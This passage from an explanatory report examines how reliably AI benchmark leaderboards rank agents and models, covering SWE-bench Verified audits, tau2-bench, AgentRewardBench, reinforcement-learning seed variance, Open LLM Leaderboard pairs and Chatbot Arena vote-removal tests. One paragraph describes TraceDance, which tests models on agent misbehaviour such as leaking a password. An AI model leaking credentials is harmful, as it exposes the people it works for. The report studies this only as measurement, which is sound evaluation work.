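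Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks from a 173-entry leaderboard dated 27 February 2026. They built an 80% rank interval for each entry and grouped entries whose intervals share a position. The top group had 13 entries. The two entries tied for first on the leaderboard came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%.

They also estimate that the winner's curse adds 0.9 points to the top score of 79.2%, though their robustness checks give 1.1 to 1.2 points. They compare this with the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, seven of which were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough, because the previous record was probably too high as well, so part of the bias cancels. The standard error of the difference between two entries is a better yardstick. For two entries whose results differ on 61 tasks, it is about 1.6 points, twice the median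 increase of 0.8.

| | Liu and colleagues | Huang | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 July 2026, 134 entries | 2 June 2026, 134 entries | 27 February 2026, 173 entries |
| Comparison | Pairs in the top thirty | Pairs in the top ten | Ranks of all entries |
| Weights | Every task equal | Every repository equal | Every task equal |
| Rule | Exact McNemar test at 5% | 95% interval excludes zero, gap of at least 2 points | 80% rank intervals share a position |
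| Result | 0 of 29 neighbours separated | 5 of 45 pairs stable | 13 entries in the leading tier |

### Why the three answers differ

Changes to the leaderboard explain little. The snapshots span five months, but in all of them two entries tie for first place at 79.2%. (The earliest snapshot has the most entries, so the auditors must have counted entries differently.)

The audits compared different pairs. Neighbouring entries are the hardest to separate, whereas the 45 pairs in the top ten also include entries far apart in the ranking, such as the leader and the tenth entry. The audits agree quite well on this point. When Liu and colleagues compared each entry with the leader, the first significant gap was to the ninth entry, which trails by 18 tasks.

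Weighting repositories equally makes the scores noisier, because a few bugs from a small repository count as much as all the bugs from a large one. For one of the two leaders, Huang gives an interval of 69.0% to 83.3%. That is about twice as wide as the usual interval for a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks, so with these weights the benchmark is only about as precise as 125 equally weighted tasks. The weights also changed 31 of the 45 gaps by at least 2 points.

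Xu and colleagues compute their 80% rank intervals from resamples of 268 tasks. Ranks vary more on 268 tasks than on 500, so these intervals are closer in width to 95% intervals on 500 tasks than they would be if the sample sizes were equal. For a single comparison, an 80% interval on 268 tasks is roughly as wide as a 92% interval on 500.

The size of the leading group also depends on the rule for forming groups. Liu and colleagues start a new tier at the first entry that is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. This puts eight entries in the top tier without a correction and 19 with Holm's correction, compared with the 13 that share a position in the other audit. A buyer who reads that an agent is "in the leading group" therefore needs to know which rule was used.

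### Shared successes and the number of informative tasks

A task can help rank a group of agents only if some of them pass it and others fail it. Liu and colleagues call the number of such tasks the benchmark's *effective size* for that group. The effective size is 468 of the 500 tasks for all 134 entries, but it falls quickly as the group is narrowed to the highest-ranked entries.

| Group | Tasks all pass | Tasks all fail | Informative tasks |
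|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

The effective size therefore depends on both the benchmark and the group of agents, and it shrinks as agents improve, even when the tasks stay the same. It equals the number of discordant tasks when comparing two agents, but for a larger group it is only an upper limit on that number for any pair.

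The top agents pass many more of the same tasks than expected by chance. The two tied leaders each passed 396 tasks and have 378 of them, or 95%, in common. If each had passed 396 tasks at random, they would have shared about 314. Among the 16 entries with at least 370 passes, the median overlap between two agents is 93.5% of the weaker agent's passes, compared with 77.4% expected by chance. Using several agents together therefore gains little. The top ten together pass 449 tasks, only 53 more than either leader alone.

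These shared successes only partly explain the difficulty of distinguishing the top agents, which Liu and colleagues attribute to them. Overlap limits how far apart two agents' scores can be, but it also reduces the noise in the difference. The two leaders disagree on 36 tasks, so a lead of 14 would be significant. If their passes had overlapped only by chance, they would have disagreed on about 165 tasks, and significance would have required a lead of 27. The test does not separate the leaders because each wins 18 of the 36 tasks.

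Dropping the tasks that every leader passes spreads the scores out without adding any power, because a paired test depends only on the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. The gap between two leaders grows, but its standard error grows by about the same factor.

Liu and colleagues dropped the easy tasks and rescored the top thirty entries. The range of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no separable neighbours. Three neighbouring pairs swapped places. Each pair must include an entry from below twentieth place, because the top twenty all have the same result on every dropped task. Dropping easy tasks still saves money, but readers may mistake the wider spread for a better ability to distinguish agents.

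Liu and colleagues calculate that, for the present gap between typical neighbours in the leading group (ignoring exact ties) to become significant, the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind, 52 times as many as it has. If the better agent won 60% of the discordant tasks, a benchmark of about 900 tasks would be enough. Both figures give only 50% power, because they put the expected gap exactly at the significance threshold. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many tasks.

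They propose accepting new tasks when agents disagree on them and the disagreement mostly favors one side. This is risky, since maintainers who choose tasks because a particular agent wins them build that agent's lead into the benchmark. Adding harder tasks without looking at which agents pass them avoids this problem.

### tau2-bench and 13 other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the same method to 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The table shows some of the others. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers in several businesses.

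| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected top score | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| tau2-bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| tau2-bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

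Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one entry in the leading tier, and seven have a correction of more than 1 point. The largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks. A benchmark with a small correction can still lack a clear winner. On WildBench, which has 988 tasks, the correction is only 0.09 points, but two models share the leading tier. Tau2-bench Telecom has a clear winner, but Xu and colleagues report that results there could be more sensitive to their assumptions about how the tasks were sampled.

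Huang compared four tau2-bench agents that had all attempted the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and could not determine which agent was better in any of the six pairs. Weighting the three domains equally changed each score by at most 2.2 points, but counting a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. OpenAI's o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% on the telecom tasks across four run settings.

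Cost can also change which agent to choose. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of the four, but o4-mini is the better choice for a buyer who would give up slightly more than 5 points of success to save a dollar per task.

### Winners that change with the weights or the labels

When every repository in SWE-bench Verified gets equal weight, TRAE, a scaffold running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, ranks first, ahead of the entries that tie for first on the ordinary score. It gets 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus. But the interval around each score extends about 7 points either way, so the data don't establish the new order any better than the old one.

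If an auditor counts every change like this as a reversal, many of the reversals will be noise. Huang tested this in a simulation where one agent was truly better in every category of task. A rule based only on how far the estimates moved incorrectly classified the result as dependent on the weights in 47 of 300 simulated evaluations. A rule that allowed for uncertainty correctly identified a stable winner in 99.7% of the 300.

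An evaluator can also calculate how much the task weights would have to change to erase a lead. Suppose one agent leads by 10 points on tasks that make up 60% of a benchmark and trails by 5 points on the rest. Its overall lead is 4 points, and erasing it would require shifting about 27 percentage points of weight to the tasks where the agent trails. A buyer can then judge whether her own work differs from the benchmark by that much. The result still needs an error bar because the observed gaps are estimates.

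The top-ranked agent on AgentRewardBench depends on the source of the labels. The benchmark contains 1,302 runs by four web agents, each labeled by human experts as a success or failure. By the experts' labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first with a success rate of 33.9%, followed by GPT-4o with 32.8%. When the labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, GPT-4o ranks first.

The model judge passes 18% of the runs that the experts failed, overstating the success rate by 7.9 points. A set of programmed checks fails 42% of the runs that the experts passed, understating the rate by 8.6 points. An equal bias across all four agents would not change their order, but a bias that favours one of them could. Each agent has a little over 300 runs, and the experts' scores put the top two about four runs apart, so a slight bias towards the second is enough to reverse their order.

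Even the experts' labels probably don't resolve that pair. Huang finds four of the six pairs stable and two unresolved when the benchmark's three fully covered groups of tasks are weighted equally, and the leaders' gap of 2.4 points is the smallest of the six. The choice of weights makes less difference here, since Claude stayed first in 1,000 random variations around equal weights.

Grading more runs with the same judge would narrow the error bar around the judge's verdict but wouldn't remove the judge's bias. Expert labels on some of the runs can help correct it. Huang used them to learn how the automatic labels relate to the experts' and then predicted success on other tasks. Averaged over all agents, the corrected success rates were within about 0.1 percentage points of the experts' 27.8%, but matching the average doesn't guarantee that the agents are ranked correctly.

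### Unequal conditions

Some comparisons have problems even before sampling error is considered. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven published agents that write reviews of biomedical literature. It scores each agent's reports on 50 topics by how well their content agrees with human-written reviews, then counts how many of the 21 pairs of agents it can order as it adds requirements.

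| Requirement | Pairs decided |
|---|---|
| Any difference in score | 21 of 21 |
| Significant paired t-test | 17 of 21 |
| Standard errors clustered by subfield | 16 of 21 |
| Bonferroni correction for all pairs | 14 of 21 |
| Matching inputs and the same underlying model | 7 of 10 |

The last requirement excludes 11 pairs regardless of their scores. Han and colleagues do not compare the top-ranked agent, LiRA, with the five agents that had to find papers themselves, because only LiRA received the bibliography of the human review it was scored against. They also exclude all six comparisons with the lowest-ranked agent, DR-Tulu, because it runs on a different model from the rest. Half of the 14 significant differences were among the excluded pairs.

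When programs receive unequal inputs, the worse one can consistently score higher. In an example from the paper, one writing program scores 0.8 times the share of relevant papers it receives, and another scores 0.5 times that share. If the first receives 20% of the papers and the second receives 40%, they score 0.16 and 0.20. If both received the same 50%, they would score 0.40 and 0.25. Testing on more topics with the unequal inputs would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

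Han and colleagues therefore declare a difference only if it exceeds the sampling margin plus a bound on the effect of unequal conditions. For LiRA's five excluded pairs, that bound was at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the typical limit of 0.21 they had set in advance.

Excluding DR-Tulu is more debatable. It makes sense for comparing the programs around the model, but a buyer choosing a complete agent gets its model too. The case against LiRA's first place is stronger. When LiRA and four other published agents all received the bibliography, LiRA came fourth of the five. Its original lead is therefore poor evidence that it is better. The new result doesn't prove that LiRA is worse, because the scoring no longer included the search for papers and only one of the ten pairwise comparisons was conclusive.

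The winner among these five also depended on whether reports were cut to a common length. AutoSurvey came third when they were cut and first at full length, where six of the ten pairs were decided. Its median report was about 250,000 words, compared with 10,000 to 47,000 for the others. An evaluator can defend either rule, but should choose one before seeing the scores.

### Rankings that mostly held

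*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks. Each score is the share of grading criteria met, averaged over three runs per task. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 34 of the 36 pairwise differences between models were significant. The other two were between models next to each other in the ranking, and are probably the two smallest gaps, of 1.1 and about 1.9 points.

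This was possible because the gaps between scores are large. The nine scores range from 24.4% to 56.4%, so adjacent scores are 4 points apart on average, compared with 0.3 points in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified. Partial credit and repeated runs also reduce the noise.

The result may still be somewhat less certain than it appears, because the 160 tasks concern only ten fictional companies. If the differences between two models had a correlation of 0.1 across tasks within a company, the correct standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large as for independent tasks, and some neighbouring pairs would probably no longer be distinguishable. The order also depends on the scoring method. Claude Fable 5 leads Muse Spark 1.1 by 3.8 points on criteria met, but if models are scored on whether they ever complete a task perfectly, they differ on 34 tasks, of which Muse Spark wins 18 and Fable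 wins 16.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how nine models respond at points where another agent had behaved badly. Its 107 small benchmarks, built from recorded sessions, test for particular kinds of bad behaviour, such as leaking a password or retrying a failed command unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples of the benchmarks. It led the second model by 4.2 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.6.

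Four models share ranks 2 to 5 and another four share ranks 6 to 9, with no significant gaps between adjacent models in either group. The leader, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the three judges, but it still ranked first without the scores it gave.

Fewer than 100 tasks can be enough to identify a clear leader. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine agents on discovering the equations behind 80 simulated systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and each did significantly better than the agent ranked below it on a paired test. The other seven solved 17 to 24, and the test found no significant difference between any two of them. In McNemar's exact test, a ten-task lead is significant only if the two agents' results differ on at most 20 tasks, so a lead of this size is easier to detect when the agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks.

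### How often rankings are unresolved

The table shows the results for neighbours and for all pairs, after any correction the auditors applied. Huang also examined DataAgentBench, which tests agents on questions about data.

| Evaluation | Unresolved neighbours | Unresolved among all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top thirty | 29 of 29 | 394 of 435 |
| SWE-bench Test, 24 entries | 9 of 23 | not given |
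| tau2-bench, four agents | not given | 6 of 6 |
| AgentRewardBench, four agents | not given | 2 of 6 |
| DataAgentBench | not given | 10 of 28 |
| UNSATZ, nine agents | 6 of 8 | 21 of 36 |
| TraceDance, nine models | 6 of 8 | not given |
| APEX-Accounting, nine models | 2 of 8 | 2 of 36 |

The share of adjacent pairs of agents whose order is unresolved is at least a quarter on all five evaluations, and at least three quarters on three of them. An overall percentage would mean little, because the rules differ and the evaluations are not a random sample. The order of two adjacent agents on a leaderboard is best treated as unresolved unless the publisher shows otherwise.

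### How often rankings reverse

Well-supported reversals are much rarer in these audits. On SWE-bench Verified, weighting repositories equally produced at most one among the 45 pairs of top-ten agents. Huang's label for this pair also covers gaps that change size without changing direction, so it may not be a reversal. Reweighting did not change the top agent on DataAgentBench or on Open Agent, a leaderboard that publishes only grouped results. On AgentRewardBench, the programmed checks and the model judge each reversed one of the six pairs.

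The better-supported reversals come from changing what the agents do. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found nine cases where two scaffolds had each run the same two models. In six, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models after a Holm correction. In two of those six, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with the other, and the gap changed by 75.5 and 83 tasks out of 500. The test establishes that the gap changed, but not that each scaffold's lead was significant by itself. Different teams made these submissions at different times, so the scaffold may not be the only cause.

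In TraceDance, Claude Opus 4.8 leads Kimi K3 by about 10 points overall, but in cases that test whether an agent applies a fix specified in an error message, Kimi passes 57.8% and Opus passes 27.8%. If the 126 cases were independent, that gap would be about five standard errors. Min and colleagues picked it out as a striking case from 28 kinds of behaviour, but it would probably remain significant even after correcting for all the possible comparisons.

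An audit that only resamples or reweights recorded results can't measure how often a new evaluation would reverse the order of two agents. Reversals could be common when the recorded results don't clearly separate the pair.

### Run noise and flawed tasks

Most of these audits have only one run of each agent on each task. Their error bars reflect both run noise and task noise, but the auditors can't separate the two, so they can't say how often a second run on the same 500 tasks would change the agents' ranking. The error bars also don't account for anything that affects a whole run, such as a temporary fault in the model's servers.

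Repeat submissions hint at how large such effects could be. Liu and colleagues found five combinations of scaffold and model that teams had submitted more than once. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 13 to 116 tasks, with a median difference of 27 tasks, or 5.4 points. Much of this may reflect real changes to the scaffolds between submissions, but the median difference is almost twice the 14 tasks that separate first place from eighth.

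Teams may also run an agent several times and submit only the best result. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five is on average about 1.7 points above the agent's mean score. The correction by Xu and colleagues adjusts for picking the highest published entry, but not for a team's selection before publication.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tasks, which are a separate problem from sampling error. If a hidden test rejects a correct fix, every agent that finds that fix is wrongly marked as failing, however many times it runs. Liu and colleagues cite an automated audit that found problems in more than a quarter of the tasks and got different rankings after removing those tasks.

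Flaws don't seem to be the main reason the leaders' results overlap so much. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each fix would take. Of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten pass, they rated 49% as taking less than 15 minutes and none as taking more than four hours. Of the 51 that all ten fail, they rated a third as taking more than an hour and only 14% as taking less than 15 minutes. That 14%, about seven tasks, would be a sensible place to start looking for faulty tests.

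## Reanalyses of reinforcement learning, language-model and human-vote rankings

Researchers who train policies to play games or control robots faced the same problem years before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a policy starts with random weights and learns from rewards, so its final quality depends partly on luck early in training. A claim that one training algorithm beats another is about all the policies the two algorithms could produce, but each training run produces only one. Because training is expensive, researchers have usually compared algorithms on five runs or fewer.

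### Five seeds against five

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016 over the whole course of training.

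There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If the ten results were typical draws from a bell curve, comparing the best five with the worst five would give a p-value of about 0.003. The experiment therefore shows that identical algorithms can look very different, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a false difference between groups of runs from the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 training runs of one algorithm and compared them. With five runs per group, a test based on bootstrap intervals found a false difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which requires stronger evidence when samples are small, did so slightly more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than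 20 runs.

Five runs are also too few to detect many real differences. When Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm using five runs of each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). With ten runs of each, it was (p = 0.0037). They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true gap of the size seen in the first comparison 51% of the time with five runs of each and 19% of the time with ten. Their p-values came from a two-sided test, which would miss it about two-thirds of the time with five runs and 30% of the time with ten.

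Running more seeds can't correct for differences between implementations. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of one algorithm with the same settings, five seeds each. The average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140 to 317. A researcher who compares a new method with a weak implementation of an old one can therefore find a large, statistically significant lead that is misleading.

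### A hundred runs on 26 Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much results vary when they come from only a few runs. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an algorithm learns each game from two to three hours of play. They then drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a researcher with 3, 5 or 10 runs might have reported.

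Published papers usually rescaled each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, averaged the runs on each game, and summarised the benchmark by the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues found that this median needs 50 to 100 runs to be reasonably precise. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. The expected median for an algorithm called SPR differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. The size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm, so comparing two algorithms doesn't cancel it out.

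Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published claims on this benchmark and three others. The last column of the table separates reversed results from unresolved ones.

| Published claim | Reanalysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OTR beats DER (Atari 100k) | With 100 runs, DER may be better | Possibly reversed |
| CURL beats DER (Atari 100k) | DER is ahead when both follow the same scoring protocol | Reversed |
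| M-IQN beats Rainbow (Atari, longer training) | Intervals for the median overlap heavily | Unresolved |
| C51 is much better than DQN (Atari, longer training) | Intervals overlap when DQN uses a newer optimiser | Unresolved |
| New algorithms beat older ones (DeepMind Control Suite, six tasks) | Most do not consistently rank above the ones they claimed to beat | Mostly unresolved |
| UCB-DrAC beats PLR (Procgen, 16 games) | UCB-DrAC wins on a random game 40% to 50% of the time | Not supported |

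The clearest reversal, between CURL and DER, comes mostly from a difference in evaluation protocol rather than from sampling error. CURL's published score used the maximum over several evaluations, while DER's used performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it did far better than CURL's published result.

The conclusions about Rainbow and DQN are based on overlapping intervals, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend computing an interval for the difference. The Procgen result uses their "probability of improvement", which is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. They report that many published improvements score only 50% to 70%, but there may still be very strong evidence that an algorithm scoring 60% is better.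 A low score means that the advantage is small or inconsistent, and the interval around the score is needed to tell whether the advantage is real.

### Interquartile means, stratified bootstraps and performance profiles

Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for ways to learn more from a few runs.

They replace the median with the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from every run on every game, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If eight scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 9.2, their mean is 1.5, which is higher than seven of the eight. The interquartile mean is 0.45, the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Outliers like 9.2 are common in Atari results, and two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one game. The interquartile mean is less sensitive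 to such outliers than the mean and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

The interquartile mean also ignores real strengths and weaknesses in the top and bottom quarters of the scores. An algorithm that fails completely on five of 26 games gets the same interquartile mean as one that does slightly better on those five and equally well on the rest, as long as the five scores stay in the bottom quarter. The measure is also poorly suited to pass-or-fail tasks, because an agent that passes 70% of them has an interquartile mean of 90%, and every agent that passes more than 75% gets 100%.

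For error bars, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game, keeps all the games, and recomputes the overall score. With three runs per game, a resample might use run 1 twice and run 3 once on one game, and a different mix on the next. They tested the method on 200 runs of DER and found that its intervals had good coverage with 10 runs per game but were too narrow with three. Because every resample uses the same games, the intervals account for noise from the runs but not from the choice of games.

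A *performance profile* shows more than any single number. For every score τ, it plots the share of runs that score above τ:

profile(τ) = average over games of (runs on that game that score above τ / runs on that game)

If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm reaches every score level more often. The curves usually cross, though. For example, the algorithm IQN scored above twice the human level more often than Rainbow, but reached lower levels less often. The median of the pooled runs is the score at which the curve falls to one half, and the mean is the area under the curve if scores can't be negative.

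It is hard to say how far practice has changed since 2021 without a survey of recent papers like the one Bean and colleagues did for language-model benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues released free software for all three methods, so the remaining obstacle is mostly the cost of training runs. That cost still matters when researchers use reinforcement learning to improve language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99, compared with about nine for a finished coding agent. *What Broke & Why* asserts that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, which is plausible but not based on a survey.

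### Forty pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Static question sets for language models are much larger than agent benchmarks, so they should separate more pairs of models. Kotawala compared all ten pairs of five small open-weight models on each of four question sets from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Kotawala calls a gap between two models unresolved if the set has too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

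| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved | Unresolved after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

Kotawala's standard for calling a pair resolved is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 points apart on a set of 10,042 questions. The usual approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, but Kotawala counts the pair as unresolved either way. At least seven of the 11 unresolved pairs are also not significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test.

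Only 16 of the 40 pairs are neighbours in the ranking, so the overall share of 28% probably understates how often neighbours are unresolved. Kotawala also examined neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found four of nine pairs unresolved. One of the four would pass an ordinary paired test (p ≈ 0.007), even after Holm's correction for nine comparisons, which leaves three of nine without a significant difference.

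The size of the gap between two of these models is a poor guide to how many questions are needed to detect it. The second and third models are 1.7 points apart, and detecting that gap would take about 780 questions. The fifth and sixth are 1.9 points apart, but detecting that gap would take about 5,800. The second and third models' results have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.45 for the fifth and sixth, so the difference between them is much less noisy.

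Clustering the questions by subject, for a claim that covers new subjects too, raises the unresolved count from four to six.

### Nine models without question-by-question results

Chandrahas had only the published average MMLU scores of his nine models. After Holm's correction, he could not distinguish three of the eight pairs of neighbouring models.

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap |
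|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points |

He did not know which questions each model answered correctly, so he had to treat the models as if they had taken separate tests. He points out that three is an upper limit, because a paired test would have more power.

The true number may well be zero. A correlation of only 0.2 between the results in each pair, below Anthropic's estimate of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models, would shrink the standard errors by about a tenth, enough to make all three gaps significant after the same correction. These three pairs therefore support publishing question-by-question results more than they support calling the models' order unresolved. Chandrahas also warns that the scores may come from different test set-ups, which a paired test would not fix.

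### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by human votes. A user submits a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The platform converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model i a score θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

It then chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, with each tie counting as half a win for both sides.

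Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that most support the leader, and refit the scores to check that the order changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough.

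Removing two of the 57,477 human votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the two votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect in a Bradley-Terry model. If the scores imply that a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

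That doesn't justify deleting the two votes. Strong models sometimes give worse answers than weak ones, and removing only one model's losses to weaker models would bias the ranking in that model's favour.

### Why vote removal is not resampling

Huang and colleagues test how much a ranking depends on a few votes by looking for the votes whose removal would most lower the leader's standing. They present the test as a complement to confidence intervals. A bootstrap, by contrast, estimates sampling error by drawing votes at random.

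A statistically significant lead can also depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,100 to 4,900, which is a significant lead. Removing 201 of the winner's votes, about 2% of the total, reverses the order. With a million votes, a lead of 2,000 is equally significant, but removing about 0.2% reverses it. The percentage needed to overturn a barely significant result shrinks as the sample grows, so a tiny percentage alone doesn't show that the data are unreliable.

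This makes it hard to compare platforms by percentage. Huang and colleagues found that they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the top model on MT-bench. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. But it also has far fewer votes and only six models, and its top model may simply have a larger lead. In professional basketball, where results are objective, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

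Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of the votes, and Chatbot Arena's leader stayed first in 77 of them. Removing 1% at random typically changes the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so losing first place in 23% of trials implies that the leader was ahead by only about 0.07 standard errors. The top two models were practically tied, and their order would reverse almost half the time in a fresh sample of the same size.

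In every other data set, the leader stayed first in all 100 random removals. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a leader ahead by only a quarter of a standard error would also stay first in nearly all of them.

### The platform's own intervals

Chatbot Arena's operators already allow for near-ties. According to Huang and colleagues, the operators compute a bootstrap interval for each model's score and give each model the best rank that these intervals allow, so several models can share first place. This favors models with wide intervals, such as new ones with few votes.

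Huang and colleagues repeated their test on this ranking. They counted any model joining or leaving the group in first place as a change.

| Data set | Votes | Removed to change the top-scoring model | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
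| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |

The intervals make most of these rankings harder to change, but a model whose interval barely misses the leader's can join the leading group after a small change. This happened on Chatbot Arena with human votes, but it does not mean that a worse model replaced a better one. On WebDev Arena, one model stopped being the sole leader after 160 votes were removed.

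A more serious concern is that the bootstrap treats votes as independent, but Huang and colleagues note that one person may vote on several prompts. Those votes form a cluster, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

Manipulated or careless votes can also distort rankings. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks, and another study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Neither the ordinary bootstrap nor the removal test can detect such votes.

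### Which rates are comparable

The share of neighbouring pairs without a significant difference can be roughly compared across language-model benchmarks and agent leaderboards if the audits use similar tests. It is three of nine on MMLU-Pro, at most three of eight on MMLU, and 29 of 29 in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference comes from sample size. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so its standard error is about a fifth of what it would be with 500 similar questions, the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The leading coding agents' scores are also unusually close together.

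Kotawala's 11 of 40 is not comparable with these figures, because it includes many pairs that are far apart in the ranking and uses a stricter definition. The reinforcement-learning results can't provide a rate, because Agarwal and colleagues re-examined well-known claims rather than a random sample of papers.

Actual reversals are even harder to compare. Kotawala and Chandrahas each analysed one set of results, so they could not observe any. The repeated runs on the flight-delay task did give a reversal rate, 28% to 44%, but for comparisons of three runs against three. Chatbot Arena's 23% depends on how many votes the researchers removed, and would have been close to 50% if they had removed half the votes.

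Dividing each lead by its standard error puts such results on a common scale. If the evaluator had no idea beforehand how large the true gap was, a lead of one standard error has about a 24% chance of reversing in a fresh sample of the same size, and a lead of 1.96 standard errors has about an 8% chance. The chance is higher for two agents chosen because they came first and second, since the winner's curse inflates the observed lead.

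## Stopping a comparison early

An evaluator who finds A's lead over B unconvincing may run more tasks and test again. If she stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, she will get false positives more than 5% of the time, because each test is another opportunity for a significant lead to arise by chance. Suppose A and B are equally good and she tests the difference after every 100 of 500 tasks. At least one of the five tests will be significant about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if each test used separate data, but it is lower here because each test reuses the data from earlier ones. It is about 8% with two tests, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of tasks, she would eventually find a significant difference between any two equal agents.

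An evaluator who fixes the number of tasks in advance avoids this problem but can waste money, because she has to plan for the smallest gap she cares about and the true gap may be much larger. A *sequential test* lets her check results along the way, using thresholds that keep the false positive rate at 5%.

### Wald's test on discordant tasks

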